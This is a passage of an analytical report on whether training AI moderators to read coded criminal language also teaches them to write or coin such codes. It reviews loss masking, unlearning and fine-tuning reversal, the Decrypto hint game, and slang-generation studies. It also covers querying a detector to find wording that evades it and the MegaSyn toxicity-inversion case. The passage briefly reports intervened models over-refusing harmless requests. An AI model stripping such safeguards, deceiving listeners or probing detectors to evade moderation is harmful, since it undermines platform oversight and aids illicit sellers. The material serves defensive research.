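Models trained with either version of SLUNG answered far better than the untrained model and almost never wrote the names. They gave about a fifth to a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model trained with the standard loss, which is a considerable drawback for a detector.

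The untrained model knew nothing about the authors but still produced names in more than half of its answers, because it copied them from the questions. A low score in the names column therefore partly shows that the model had learned to write "she" where another would repeat the name. The questions also gave the name and asked for the facts, which tests something like decoding. Reuse goes from the meaning to the word, so a test of it would describe an author and ask for the name. The masked model would probably do badly on that test, because it had no practice at predicting the names, but the published scores don't measure this.

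### Why code words are harder to mask

SLUNG can keep a model from learning to write a token only if its classifier flags that token, and code words look harmless. The classifier in the Reddit experiment looked for overt toxicity, so it would pass most posts that mention "snow". The model would then train on those posts with the standard loss and learn to write them.

A developer could use a better classifier, but even the best available ones miss a lot. GPT-5.4, when given a taxonomy of disguises, still missed almost four in ten of the coded expressions in Firoozfar and colleagues' English posts, and a mask based on its labels would leave those expressions under the standard loss. The method is also partly circular, because it takes a good detector of coded language to train one. A large, slow model with a glossary can label text for a small, fast one, but the small model will miss much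 of what the large one misses.

Work on medical text shows more clearly how much labelling errors matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to prevent them from learning medicine, which served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the researchers masked the loss on these tokens, exactly as in masked SLUNG. In another, they also replaced the tokens with a blank symbol, which removed them from the model's input. When they deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it marked far more text, but the models then became somewhat worse at everything else.

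With coded language, a lower threshold would also mark many posts about the weather. Under masking that does little harm, because "snow" also appears in plenty of unmarked text. The unlikelihood version would penalise the model for writing an ordinary word, and Wang and colleagues already had problems when they penalised text that was only possibly toxic. Masking is therefore safer for code words that also have an innocent meaning.

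Some researchers try to make training tolerate missing labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes methods that steer what a model learns from labeled text into a chosen set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. What the model learns from unlabeled text on the same subject tends to end up there too, and in earlier work this held even when the classifier had found only half of the harmful samples. Deleting everything the model knows about a code presumably removes its ability to read the code as well as write it, so these methods would suit coded language well only if the aim were for the model to understand none of it.

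Even with perfect labels, the developer has to decide how much of each message to mask. Rathi and Radford used the same loss as SLUNG but got nearly the opposite result. Their filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, most likely because they masked whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", whereas Wang and colleagues masked the authors' names and trained normally on the facts. A model learns what a masked word means from the unmarked words after it, so it learns little about "snow" if the developer masks the whole drug post. If the developer masks only "snow", the model is still trained to write the rest of the post, including the seller's tone and the structure of the offer, and a user who already knows the code word could supply it.

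Innocent-looking text can also teach a model to write code words. A newspaper article explaining that dealers call cocaine "snow" gives the model practice at going from the meaning to the word, which is what reuse requires, and no toxicity classifier would mark it. A developer who wanted to prevent reuse would have to find and mask the code words in journalism, dictionaries and research papers as well as in criminal chats.

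The evidence that SLUNG models remain good readers also comes from an easier task than decoding. Wang and colleagues' probe separated toxic comments from harmless ones, whereas a reader of coded language has to separate two uses of the same word. In Rathi and Radford's filtered models, a probe could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but it struggled with the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models mostly distinguish tokens they have trained on from tokens they haven't. That would help little with "snow", which every model has trained on thousands of times.

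The method could still work for coded language. A developer could take a list of known codes, have a large model mark their coded uses, mask those words wherever they occur, and test the trained model from word to meaning and from meaning to word. That experiment would take little compute with a model the size of OLMo 1B. Until somebody runs it, SLUNG is evidence that training can teach a model to read something without teaching it to write it, but only weak evidence that this would hold for coded language.

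### What further training could restore

Masking withholds writing practice during only one stage of training. If the model's weights are open, anyone could later train it on a group's own posts using the standard loss. After masking, Wang and colleagues trained their models further only with harmless instruction tuning, so their experiments don't show how long the separation between reading and writing would survive a deliberate attempt to undo it.

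Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a model that can read the material would learn to write it faster than one that has never seen it. They fine-tuned their filtered models on medical articles until each predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with masked loss needed less than a quarter as much text as the model that had seen only blanks. The masked-loss model could use the medical words as context during training, which probably gave it a head start. If so, the part of SLUNG that teaches reading also makes the protection against writing easier to remove.

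The strongest results for filtering come from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by training on about 300 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still knew much less than an unfiltered one, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers caution that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since this retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect attackers would have more trouble getting good training text, and note that the 24,453 documents they used belonged to a project that had cost more than $200,000.

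That obstacle hardly exists for coded language. A group that uses a code produces suitable training text every day at no cost, and its members can judge the quality themselves. A model also has less to learn. Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary has 340 entries, and an attacker interested in one group would need only a fraction of them.

O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering suppresses precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, much better than it suppresses general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Coded language involves both. The meaning of an arbitrary code word is a precise fact, and filtering might well keep it out of a model. Hinting at a meaning without stating it is a general tendency, so common in jokes, advertising and fiction that no filter could remove it without ruining the model. Filtering should therefore limit the reuse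 of obscure codes more than the coining of new ones.

A prompt can also supply facts that filtering kept out of a model's weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. A glossary would work the same way, as would the ten sample posts from which Llama 3.3 worked out most of the Incels forum's slang. This can be useful for a hosted model, since its owner could train it on filtered text and add the glossary only for moderators.

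Unlearning means trying to remove an ability that a model has already acquired. One well-known method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that its activations on unwanted text become close to random while those on other text stay the same. Rathi and Radford found RMU easier to reverse than any of their filters. An RMU model needed a third as much medical text to recover as one trained with masked loss, and a thirteenth as much as one that had seen blanks in place of medical text. *Deep Ignorance* tested another method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of unwanted text. It stopped models from using a passage in the prompt, but not once the researchers had also fine-tuned them on the subject. Even where circuit breaking worked, it would make a moderation model much less useful, because the model couldn't use the glossary in its prompt.

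Another approach is to keep the model's knowledge but remove its ability to act on that knowledge. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for parameters that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters need for answering harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. They found that these made up at most about one parameter in 100,000. Setting them to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers prevented the models from refusing. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) similarly reports that a model's early layers detect that a prompt is harmful and its last layers produce the harmful text.

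This is the closest anyone has come to a large model that reads harmful material without writing it, but it has several weaknesses as a remedy here. The separation appears mainly in models already trained to refuse harmful requests, and the altered models also refused harmless requests more often, for instance about personal finance. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge the same way but could not do so without damaging the rest of the model. So their method would probably leave the link between "cocaine" and "snow" in place and remove only the readiness to help an obvious dealer, while a request for a coded message may not look harmful at all. Fine-tuning the altered models on harmful examples also restored most of the lost ability.

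Starting earlier may make protections last longer. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models were generally safer, even after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, if developers introduced safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. Wang and colleagues applied SLUNG only in the last steps of pretraining, so using it throughout might produce longer-lasting protections than theirs. It would also cost far more, and the developer would have to mark the risky words before knowing which codes will matter.

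### Models that only return a score

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by building a classifier, which takes a message and returns only a label or a score. If the platform keeps the weights private, its users cannot make the model write a message, however well it detects the code.

If a classifier's weights leak, how much protection remains depends on the model it was built from. A classifier made by replacing the last layer of a large language model keeps nearly all of that model's parameters. Someone with the weights could attach a new output layer, or the original one if the base model is public, and recover much of the model's ability to write.

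A small model built for reading is a safer base. De Kock and colleagues' detector was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, not to continue a message from its beginning. It could still suggest which of a forum's words fits a gap. Rathi and Radford's medical classifier had only 224 million parameters, in two halves that read the text in opposite directions, with a single linear layer on top to classify it. It reached an F1 score of 0.894, against 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Part of the improvement came from pretraining the small model on text that suited the task. A platform might pretrain a small model on a group's posts and get one that reads them well but is too small to write convincingly.

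Medical vocabulary, however, is much easier to spot than a code made of everyday words. The large models that can interpret an unfamiliar code from context rely on general knowledge and reading comprehension, which small models have much less of. Firoozfar and colleagues' simple classifiers did far worse than the large models. A small neural model should do better than those classifiers, but probably not well enough to replace a large model on new codes. A small classifier makes most sense for known codes at the early, low-compute stages of moderation, where it would process every message. Doubtful cases would still go to a large model that can write.

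## Whether a good reader of codes can invent new ones

Training on criminal or extremist language can teach a model existing codes directly, but it could help the model invent new ones only by teaching something more general, most plausibly how people interpret words. A model that can predict how both a drug dealer's customers and a moderator would interpret a message could in principle look for wording that only the customers understand.

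### The argument that reading implies writing

Linguists have a mathematical version of this argument, the Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this model, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. As Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain, it starts with a literal listener, who knows what the words mean and usually treats everything they could refer to as equally likely. The speaker then chooses an utterance with probability

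S(u | m) ∝ exp(α log L(m | u))

where m is the meaning the speaker has in mind and u is a possible utterance. L(m | u) is the probability that the listener arrives at m after hearing u, and S(u | m) is the probability that the speaker says u to convey m. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities one divides each utterance's score by the sum of all the scores. The right-hand side is the same as L(m | u) raised to the power α.

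The number α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best wording. At α = 0 the speaker chooses at random among the true utterances, and as α grows the speaker gets closer to always choosing the clearest one. The full model also subtracts a penalty for long or awkward utterances.

Suppose the listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker can use only one word to pick out the blue circle. "Circle" fits one object, so L is 1, while "blue" fits two, so L is ½. The speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time when α = 1 and four-fifths of the time when α = 2. A more sophisticated listener who hears "blue" can reason that somebody who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", so the blue square is more likely, by 60% to 40% when α = 1.

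If people or models write this way, a better reader is automatically a better writer, because the speaker's formula contains the listener's. But the formula only ranks a given set of utterances, and someone who coins a code has to think of the candidates first. A language model might also know how a listener would interpret a word but not use that knowledge when it writes, which in the formula would mean an accurate L and an α close to zero.

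Hiding the meaning from an eavesdropper makes the problem harder. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, extend the model to this case by replacing log L(m | u) with

U(u, m) = β log L(m | u) + ε log(1 − E(m | u))

where E(m | u) is the probability that the eavesdropper works out the meaning. The weights β and ε, both between 0 and 1, set how much it matters that the friend understands and that the eavesdropper doesn't.

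A speaker might choose between a plain wording, which the friend and the eavesdropper would each understand with probability 0.9, and a vaguer one, which the friend would understand with probability 0.6 and the eavesdropper with probability 0.2. With α = 1 and no eavesdropper, the speaker uses the plain wording 60% of the time. With an eavesdropper and both weights set to 1, the plain wording scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the vague one 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the speaker uses the vague one 84% of the time.

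If the friend and the eavesdropper interpret every word alike, the score is p(1 − p), which is highest when each of them understands half the time. A useful code therefore requires the friend to know something that the eavesdropper doesn't. Groups that use coded language usually have such knowledge, from a shared history or a private channel. A detector that reads as well as the group's members removes this advantage, which is one reason to train good readers.

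The speaker also needs an accurate picture of two readers, the group member and the eavesdropper. Lupu and colleagues show that a speaker who misjudges the eavesdropper does worse even if every choice is otherwise perfect. Training on a group's posts teaches a model how members read, but very little about what a detector would catch. A moderation model is partly an exception, since it is a detector and probably makes many of the same judgements as other detectors.

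### Decrypto, a game of secret hints

Lupu and colleagues tested how well language models handle this problem using their own three-player version of the board game Decrypto. Alice gives hints, Bob tries to understand them and Eve tries to intercept them. Alice and Bob share the same four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, for the whole game. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one public hint for each digit. If the keywords are "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane" and the code is 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".

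Bob and Eve then guess the code separately, after which all three players see the code and both guesses. Eve wins once Bob has guessed wrong twice or she has guessed right twice. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns. Hints must be real words that refer to a keyword's meaning, not its spelling or sound, and must rely only on public knowledge.

On the first turn, Eve has one chance in 24 of guessing the code. After that, she can see which earlier hints belonged to which number. If the hints for number 3 so far are "lightning" and "Zeus", another hint about storms reveals that digit to Eve, even though she has never seen the keyword.

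The researchers compared language models with a much simpler program based on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. As Alice, the program picks a hint at random from the 16 nouns closest to the keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the nearest keyword. The researchers also recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1-70B, an open-weights model, which played Eve. The table shows how several teams did against that same Eve, with the machine teams' results averaged over three runs of 32 games.

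| Alice and Bob | Games won | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 40% | 6.9 |
| Word2Vec embeddings | 15% | 6.0 |
| GloVe embeddings | 15% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 1% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1% | 3.8 |

GPT-4o never lost these games through misunderstanding, because its hints were always clear enough for Bob, but Eve understood them too. When GPT-4o played all three roles, Eve won every game by interception, after 3.6 turns on average. The hints were often close to synonyms. In one game, Llama 3.1-8B hinted at "horse" with "steed", "charger" and "mount", and then with "beast".

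The rules favour Eve, who needs only two correct guesses in eight turns, so a low win rate doesn't by itself show that the hints were bad. But people playing under the same rules against the same Eve won four of ten games. Although the sample is small and the players were not a representative group, the difference is too large for the rules to explain.

Models did much better as Eve. In a replay of the ten human games, other models intercepted the same hints. Llama 3.1-70B averaged 8.3 correct interceptions, GPT-4o 10, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 14 and DeepSeek-R1 15. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 as Eve, people would have won only 20% of the games.

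Models that were good at eavesdropping were not always good at understanding hints meant for them. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Bob in the human games, the team won 6.7% of them, compared with 40% with the original human Bob. With Claude 3.7, the best replacement, the team won 16.7%. People giving each other hints can rely on a shared background that a model interprets less well, even though it has the keywords that Eve lacks.

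The embedding programs show that a team can keep secrets without understanding much. When the researchers let Alice choose from more distant words, two programs with the same embeddings still communicated without error because they associated words identically. Programs with different embeddings had less in common. For GloVe, the 50th closest word to "fire" is "oil", which is not among the 1,000 closest for Word2Vec. Once Alice could choose from more than 128 words per keyword, most games between these mismatched partners ended in misunderstanding. Shared embeddings work like a code agreed in private, so they don't help a program communicate with a partner who lacks them. When a human played Alice, the programs lost every game as Bob.

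### Why good interceptors gave poor hints

Lupu and colleagues also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. After Alice gave her hints, they asked the model playing her to predict Eve's guess. Claude 3.7, o1, GPT-4o and a smaller DeepSeek model predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she got it right about 52% of the time. These models made this mistake even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random, and even when the prompt stressed that Eve did not know the keywords; only Llama 3.1-70B avoided it.

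These models therefore expected their hints to fail and gave them anyway. The researchers conclude that models often ignore the risk of interception altogether when they choose hints. This leaves a gap in the argument from reading to writing, because a model can have the knowledge it needs to predict a reader's response and not use it when it writes. In this case the predictions were also poor, because the models assumed Eve knew what they knew.

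In another test, the researchers asked the model playing Eve to guess the keywords, then revealed them and asked what another interceptor would have guessed without seeing them. Most models' answers usually allowed for the other player not knowing the keywords. But their predictions matched their own earlier guesses in at most 10% of cases, so they did not consistently predict how an uninformed reader would interpret the same hints.

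Training might close this gap, but the evidence is mixed. Lupu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on theory-of-mind problems. It made 4.0 interceptions in the replayed human games, compared with 6.3 for the original model, though the uncertainty is large enough that the two may be equally good. Lupu and colleagues did not report how well the fine-tuned model gave hints.

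*Playing Along* (2026) provides better evidence that learning to read a listener can help a model write for that listener. The paper trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weights model, to play a defender who talks with an attacker and tries to leave the attacker with false beliefs. One version of the training rewarded the model only for predicting what the attacker believed, and another rewarded it only for fooling the attacker. The prompt contained no advice on strategy.

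| Reward during training | Attacker fooled | Attacker's beliefs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| Predicting beliefs | 34.7% | 29.3% |
| Fooling the attacker | 42.7% | 39.3% |

Each kind of training improved both skills. Practice at fooling a listener improved prediction even more than practice at prediction did, perhaps because a model can't reliably fool a listener without some idea of what the listener believes. This supports the general argument but covers only half of what coining a code requires. A code must fool outsiders while friends still understand it, and here no friend had to understand the defender. The model also practised in live conversation with a listener, which a moderation model doesn't do when it learns to label stored messages.

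The published Decrypto scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still reports that models lag behind people and word embeddings on key measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, repeats the 2025 findings and adds that reasoning models do worse than older ones. This is true of the theory-of-mind tests, but in the replayed human games Claude 3.7, a reasoning model, was the best at decoding and among the best at intercepting.

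Language models have improved a lot since then, and current ones may give considerably better hints. But some indirect evidence suggests that the underlying weakness persists. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran an older test of whether models can keep track of who knows what, using 174 of its 870 sets of questions, and found that newer models still do worse than people. That test involved no secret hints, so it doesn't show how newer models would do at Decrypto.

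Decrypto also differs from real moderation in ways that make Eve's job both easier and harder than a moderator's. Eve learns the true code after every turn, whereas nobody tells a moderator what last week's messages meant. But Alice can change her hints every turn, while a code used by hundreds of people has to stay the same long enough for them to learn it, which gives a detector many examples. The game also forbids altered spellings and sound-alikes, so it doesn't measure the simplest kinds of algospeak. It is closest to dog whistles and to drug slang such as "snow", which depend on meaning and association.

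### What models produce when asked for new slang

Decrypto tests whether a hint works, and each hint is needed only once. Wu and Sun (2025) studied lasting vocabulary in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B write 58,197 slang entries, each with a term, a definition and an example sentence, and compared them with 9,115 human-contributed entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. The models chose the meaning for some entries and received a definition from the dictionary for others. The researchers asked for made-up words, existing words with new meanings, or either.

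Wu and Sun use "reuse" for giving an existing word a new meaning. Here it still counts as coining, because the code is new.

The dictionary contained a fairly even mix of made-up words and old words with new meanings. When the models could choose, they strongly preferred made-up words. (According to one sentence in the paper, GPT-4o produced only 3 made-up words in 1,000 entries, but this contradicts the rest of that paragraph, so the 3 were presumably old words.) The preference was much weaker when GPT-4o had to express a meaning from the dictionary.

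This preference is mostly wrong for somebody trying to hide a message, because a made-up word stands out more than an everyday one such as "snow". But it is only a default, and Wu and Sun obtained at least 1,000 entries of each type from the models simply by asking for them.

The made-up words also differed in form. When software split each word into meaningful parts, human slang averaged 2.03 parts per word. GPT-4o's words averaged 2.63 when it chose the meaning and 2.44 when it didn't, and Llama's averaged 1.70. GPT-4o joined two whole words more often than it blended parts of words, especially when it worked from dictionary definitions, while Llama did relatively little of either.

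When GPT-4o chose its own meanings, its compounds were also closer in meaning to their parts than human slang compounds were. This should make a new word's meaning easier for both the intended reader and a detector to guess.

When GPT-4o gave existing words new slang meanings, it moved further from the usual meaning on average than people did, but the distance varied much less. Human slang ranged from small extensions of a word's meaning to very remote ones. The uniformity of GPT-4o's slang might help a detector learn to recognise codes that a particular model has produced, although Wu and Sun did not test that.

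The definitions differed most in their topics. The human ones were mostly about sex, money, insults and other people, while GPT-4o's were about energy, excitement, laughter and surprise. Wu and Sun suspect that safety training steers models towards pleasant subjects. If so, what a model invents without direction is weak evidence of what it could invent for a drug seller, particularly one who has removed the safety training from an open-weights model.

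Another weakness of the comparison is that some of the supposedly new slang wasn't new. GPT-4o's entries included "doomscroll", "couch potato" and "scatterbrain", all with their established meanings, so in these cases the model was recalling existing slang. The researchers looked up each term in Wiktionary, an online dictionary, to separate made-up words from old ones, but an old word could pass this check without having a new meaning. The study measured how inventive the words look, but nobody read the entries to see whether they would understand them, so it doesn't show whether the words would work as codes.

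### Training a model on slang

Wu and Sun also ran the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on sets of 1,000 slang entries, each set taken from either the human dictionary or GPT-4o, and held out a fifth of each set to monitor training. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 1,000 new entries.

Fine-tuning changed how Llama coined slang, mainly by making it imitate the examples. Training on words made up by humans raised the average number of parts in Llama's made-up words from 1.70 to 1.81, and training on words made up by GPT-4o raised it to about 2. Training on old words with new meanings moved Llama's slang slightly further from the words' usual meanings, from 1.22 to about 1.26 on the researchers' distance scale.

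Fine-tuning hardly changed how well Llama understood slang. It chose the right definition from four options 91.0% of the time before training on human slang and 91.4% after. On slang from film and television subtitles, its score fell from 84.4% to 82.8%. The definitions it wrote moved somewhat closer to the correct ones, probably because it had learned the dictionary's style.

Another task gave the model a definition and a sentence with a gap, and asked which of four slang words filled the gap. Like using an existing code, this requires going from a meaning to a word. Llama scored 89.1% before training and 88.2% after. GPT-4o beat Llama at both this task and choosing definitions, so the model that was better at one was also better at the other. Both models were better at choosing definitions than words on the dictionary slang, but the reverse was true on the subtitles.

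These results show that a model's style of coining words can change while its ability to read slang barely does. Because reading hardly improved, they can't show whether better reading leads to better coining. Wu and Sun also tested coining on model copies trained on one type of slang, but tested reading on copies trained on a mixture. Every copy was trained on terms, definitions and examples together, so none was trained only to read.

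### When models write what they cannot read

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models may not need to read well to write well. People can usually understand a kind of text before they can write it expertly. A language model, however, learns by directly reproducing expert text, so it could write better than it understands. The paper therefore predicts that a person who writes as well as a model would be clearly better at understanding.

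The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 language datasets, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. In one version the model wrote an answer, and in the other it picked the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at picking, and on 7 of those both models did. Their weakness at picking was clearest when the wrong options were difficult. When choosing summaries of news articles, GPT-4 scored 100% if the wrong options were obviously wrong and 19% if they were subtly wrong.

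GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own text. It wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

These models are several generations old, and the result partly reflects how the researchers scored the two versions, since many continuations of a dialogue are acceptable but only one option in a list is correct. The same difference helps to explain why Decrypto found the opposite. A hint has to satisfy two conditions, and most fluent, sensible hints fail one of them. Coded language can resemble either case. A post that uses "snow" in its usual coded sense needs only to sound right to people who know the word, while a new code must also get past a detector.

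A low decoding score doesn't show that a model can't write in code. The model may have seen enough examples to continue a coded conversation fluently and still fail to explain it. To find out whether a moderation model could help someone who misuses it, a developer has to test directly how well it writes in code.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measured a model's ability to invent terms before and after training it on illicit jargon. The experiment would be fairly simple, and researchers could run it safely with drug slang that went out of use decades ago. They would keep one copy of a model unchanged, train another only to label messages, and train a third to predict the messages word by word. Each copy would then explain old terms, use them in new sentences and invent terms for harmless subjects.

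To count as a working code, an invented term would have to be new for that meaning, clear to people who know the jargon, unclear to outsiders, and missed by a detector. The researchers would also need to give the unchanged copy a few sample messages in its prompt. If it then invented codes as well as the trained copies did, the training would have added nothing that a misuser couldn't get by putting samples in the prompt.

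On present evidence, the copy trained only to label messages would probably get better at decoding but little better at inventing new terms. The copy trained to predict the messages should get better at using the old terms, and its inventions would probably start to resemble them. It is much less certain that those inventions would work better. The models in Decrypto knew plenty of words and intercepted well, but they didn't use what they knew about readers when they chose their hints. Training on more jargon wouldn't fix that, but letting an agent revise its wording in response to a moderator's verdicts might.

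## Using a detector to find wording it misses

A detector that only returns a score can still help someone write a coded message. A drug seller could submit several versions of an advertisement and post the one with the lowest score, without knowing how the detector works. Training a model to read coded language but not to write it therefore doesn't prevent this misuse.

The models in Decrypto judged the eavesdropper badly. Querying a detector also makes up for this weakness, because people can see how it classifies a message instead of guessing.

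How much a seller learns from a query depends on the form of the detector's answer. A label of "allowed" or "violation" shows only whether one version passes. A score between 0 and 1 also shows which of two blocked versions came closer to passing, and an explanation may identify the word that got the message blocked. Explanations are easier to get now that language models are replacing older classifiers. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs, notes that platforms are turning to language models as Perspective API shuts down. The audit also found that adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed how models justified their decisions more than it changed the decisions. A model's stated reason may therefore not reliably show what would change its decision.

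### A toxicity predictor turned around

A well-known chemistry experiment shows how a tool for avoiding toxic molecules can also help someone look for them. The organisers of a 2021 Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to discuss how people might misuse its software. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposed new molecules, and machine-learning models scored each one. A molecule gained points if the models predicted it would act on the drug's target in the body, and lost points if they predicted it would be toxic.

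The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, wrote the 2022 article *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* with Fabio Urbina and two other colleagues. They reported reversing part of this scoring, so that the program rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, and steering the program towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than the known ones. The same predictions that help chemists avoid toxic molecules can therefore help someone find a poison.

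Turning a proposed molecule into a weapon takes much more work. The researchers made and tested none of the molecules, and in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, biodefence specialist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that past weapons programmes often failed to turn theory into practice. The predictions may also be wrong. *Underestimations in the In Silico-Predicted Toxicities of V-Agents* reports, as its title indicates, that software underestimates the toxicity of VX and its relatives. And a poisoner may have little use for a new molecule. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) points out that traditional agents are easier to use because chemists already know how to make them.

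Such tools still cause concern. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, have reviewed the subject. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that AI tools for designing molecules could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals.

### Where the analogy fails

Searching for a wording that passes moderation is easier than searching for a weapon because the text needs no further work once it is found. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) lists the steps that remain after somebody has designed a molecule, including obtaining ingredients, making the substance, purifying it, producing enough of it and deploying it. Each step requires skill or equipment. A drug seller who finds a wording that passes can post it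 within seconds.

The detector's score is also more dependable than a toxicity prediction. MegaSyn's models estimated a physical property that only a laboratory could confirm. If the seller queries the same detector that the platform uses, with the same settings, a message that passes the seller's test will also pass the platform's detector. Only a later stage of moderation, such as a human reviewer or a complaint from another user, could then stop it.

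In another respect the chemists had the easier task, because their models predicted the property they were looking for, toxicity. A drug seller needs a message that gets a low moderation score and keeps its meaning for customers, and the detector measures only the score. A search that relied on the detector alone would drift towards harmless text, such as remarks about the weather, because that scores low too.

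An exposed code soon needs replacing, whereas a nerve agent stays toxic after the authorities learn of it, so a poisoner has good reason to stay with known agents. In most cases, finding a new code does far less harm than finding a new nerve agent, since it may only let someone post a single drug advertisement.

One remedy from chemistry wouldn't transfer well to moderation. Campbell and colleagues propose adding random errors to the training data for the most dangerous molecules, so that a model trained on the data predicts badly for those molecules and normally for others. In their experiments, simply leaving the dangerous molecules out didn't work, because the models extrapolated from the rest. A drug company can often manage without accurate predictions about nerve agents, but a moderation detector needs to be reliable on coded language because detecting it is its main job. Ekins's suggestions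 carry over more easily. For example, limiting how many molecules each user can generate corresponds to limiting queries to a detector.

### The balance between being understood and being caught

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express the evader's problem as a formula. Let d be the level of alteration, for example the number of words that the writer has changed. U(d) is the share of the audience that correctly works out the meaning, and D(d) is the probability that the detector flags the message. The evader chooses the d that maximises

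U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

This is roughly the share of the audience that both receives the message and understands it. The share is close to zero at both extremes, because the detector stops nearly every unaltered message, which everyone would have understood, and nobody understands the extremely altered messages, which all get through. This measure matches the formula that Lupu and colleagues used for secret hints, with both weights set to 1.

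Fillies and colleagues assume that understanding falls along an S-shaped curve,

U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(d − β))),

where β is the level at which half the audience still understands and α sets how steeply the curve falls. They call the point at which the majority stops understanding the Majority Understandable Modulation. It depends on the audience, because people with more shared background can follow heavier alteration, which raises β. They propose the same shape for detection.

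If the detection curve is equally steep and reaches one half at level b, the best level for the evader is halfway between b and β. With α = 1, β = 4 and b = 2, that is level 3, where 73% of the audience understands, the detector flags 27% of messages, and the score is 0.53. If a better detector raises b to 4, so that its curve matches the audience's, the best score falls to 0.25.

The formula assumes that the evader wants the largest possible audience. That is true of a propagandist, but a drug seller needs only a few customers. If the seller can explain the code to them privately, U for those customers is close to 1 however obscure the wording, and the seller only has to avoid detection.

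The formula also leaves out punishment. It counts a flagged message only as lost, although the writer may also lose an account or face arrest. A fuller version could subtract a penalty c for each detection, giving U(1 − D) − cD. The larger c is, the more the writer should prefer wording that is hard to detect, even if fewer people understand it.

### What the experiment measured

To test whether heavier alteration lowers both detection and comprehension, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short English sentences containing COVID-19 misinformation. They altered each sentence in seven ways and at five levels, from about 10% to 50% of its words, which produced 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item contained misinformation. In a second test, the researchers measured comprehension by how well the same models restored the original words.

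The experiment covered 49 combinations of seven models and seven kinds of alteration. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 combinations and comprehension fell significantly in 33. The results support the proposed trade-off for most combinations, but more clearly for detection than for comprehension.

No people took part, so the results can't show how quickly a human audience stops understanding. Restoring the exact word is also a stricter test than getting the gist, which is usually all a reader needs. People might easily recognise a spelling that is difficult for a model, or miss a substitution that a model has encountered many times. The researchers accept that they still need experiments with people.

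Using the same models as readers and detectors may also have made the two results more alike, because a model that can't work out what a sentence claims has little basis for calling it misinformation. But some models reliably flagged sentences whose words they had trouble restoring, perhaps because the text looked abnormal. In other cases, models could restore the words but no longer flagged the claim, so better decoding won't always produce a better detector.

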